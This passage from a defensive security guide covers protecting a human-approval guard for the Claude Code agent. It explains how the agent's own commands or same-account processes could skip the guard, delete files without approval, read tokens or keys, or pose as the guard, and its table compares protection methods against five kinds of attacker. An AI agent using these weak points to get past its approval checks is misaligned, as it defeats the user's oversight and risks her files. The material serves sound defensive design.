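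The harness remains exposed because it runs as Ana. A program that alters Claude Code itself can make it skip the guard. The test script could also delete the `shop` folder directly, without requesting approval.

Moving the agent to its own account often solves more problems. If the harness and its commands run as `agent`, Ana's guard can stay under her account and show prompts on her screen. The agent's commands can't change the guard or read her private files. She has to give `agent` access to the project folder, which can be awkward with editors and Git. The commands can still tamper with the harness, so files that `agent` can change remain at risk, but her other files are much safer.

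### The methods against the five parties

The table assumes a correct implementation of each method. "Agent's own commands" have the powers of a same-account process unless the cell mentions a sandbox.

| Method | Web page | Another user's process | Same-account process | Repository contents | Agent's own commands |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Inherited pipe | Can't connect | Can't connect | Can change the hook's settings or script | Can add hooks once the user trusts the folder | The sandbox protects Claude Code's settings and `.claude/hooks` |
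| Owner-only socket with user ID check | Can't connect | Stopped | Not stopped | No effect | Stopped if the sandbox blocks the socket |
| Bearer token on a port | Stopped | Stopped as a client, but can pose as the guard | Can read the token | No effect | Stopped as a client if the sandbox hides the token |
| Host and origin checks | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | No effect | Stopped only if the sandbox blocks the port |
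| Keyed hash in both directions | Stopped | Stopped on both sides | Can read the key | No effect | Stopped if the sandbox hides the key |
| Code signature | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped unless it can act through a genuine program | No effect | Same as a same-account process |
| Managed hooks only | Depends on the channel | Depends on the channel | Can't change the hook's settings, but can stop its process | Can't add hooks | Can't change the hook's settings |
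| Guard under a separate account, with a managed hook that checks its user ID | Can't connect to the socket | Can't pose as the guard | Can't pose as the guard, but can alter the harness | Can't change the guard's policy | The sandbox also protects the harness if its files are outside the writable folders |
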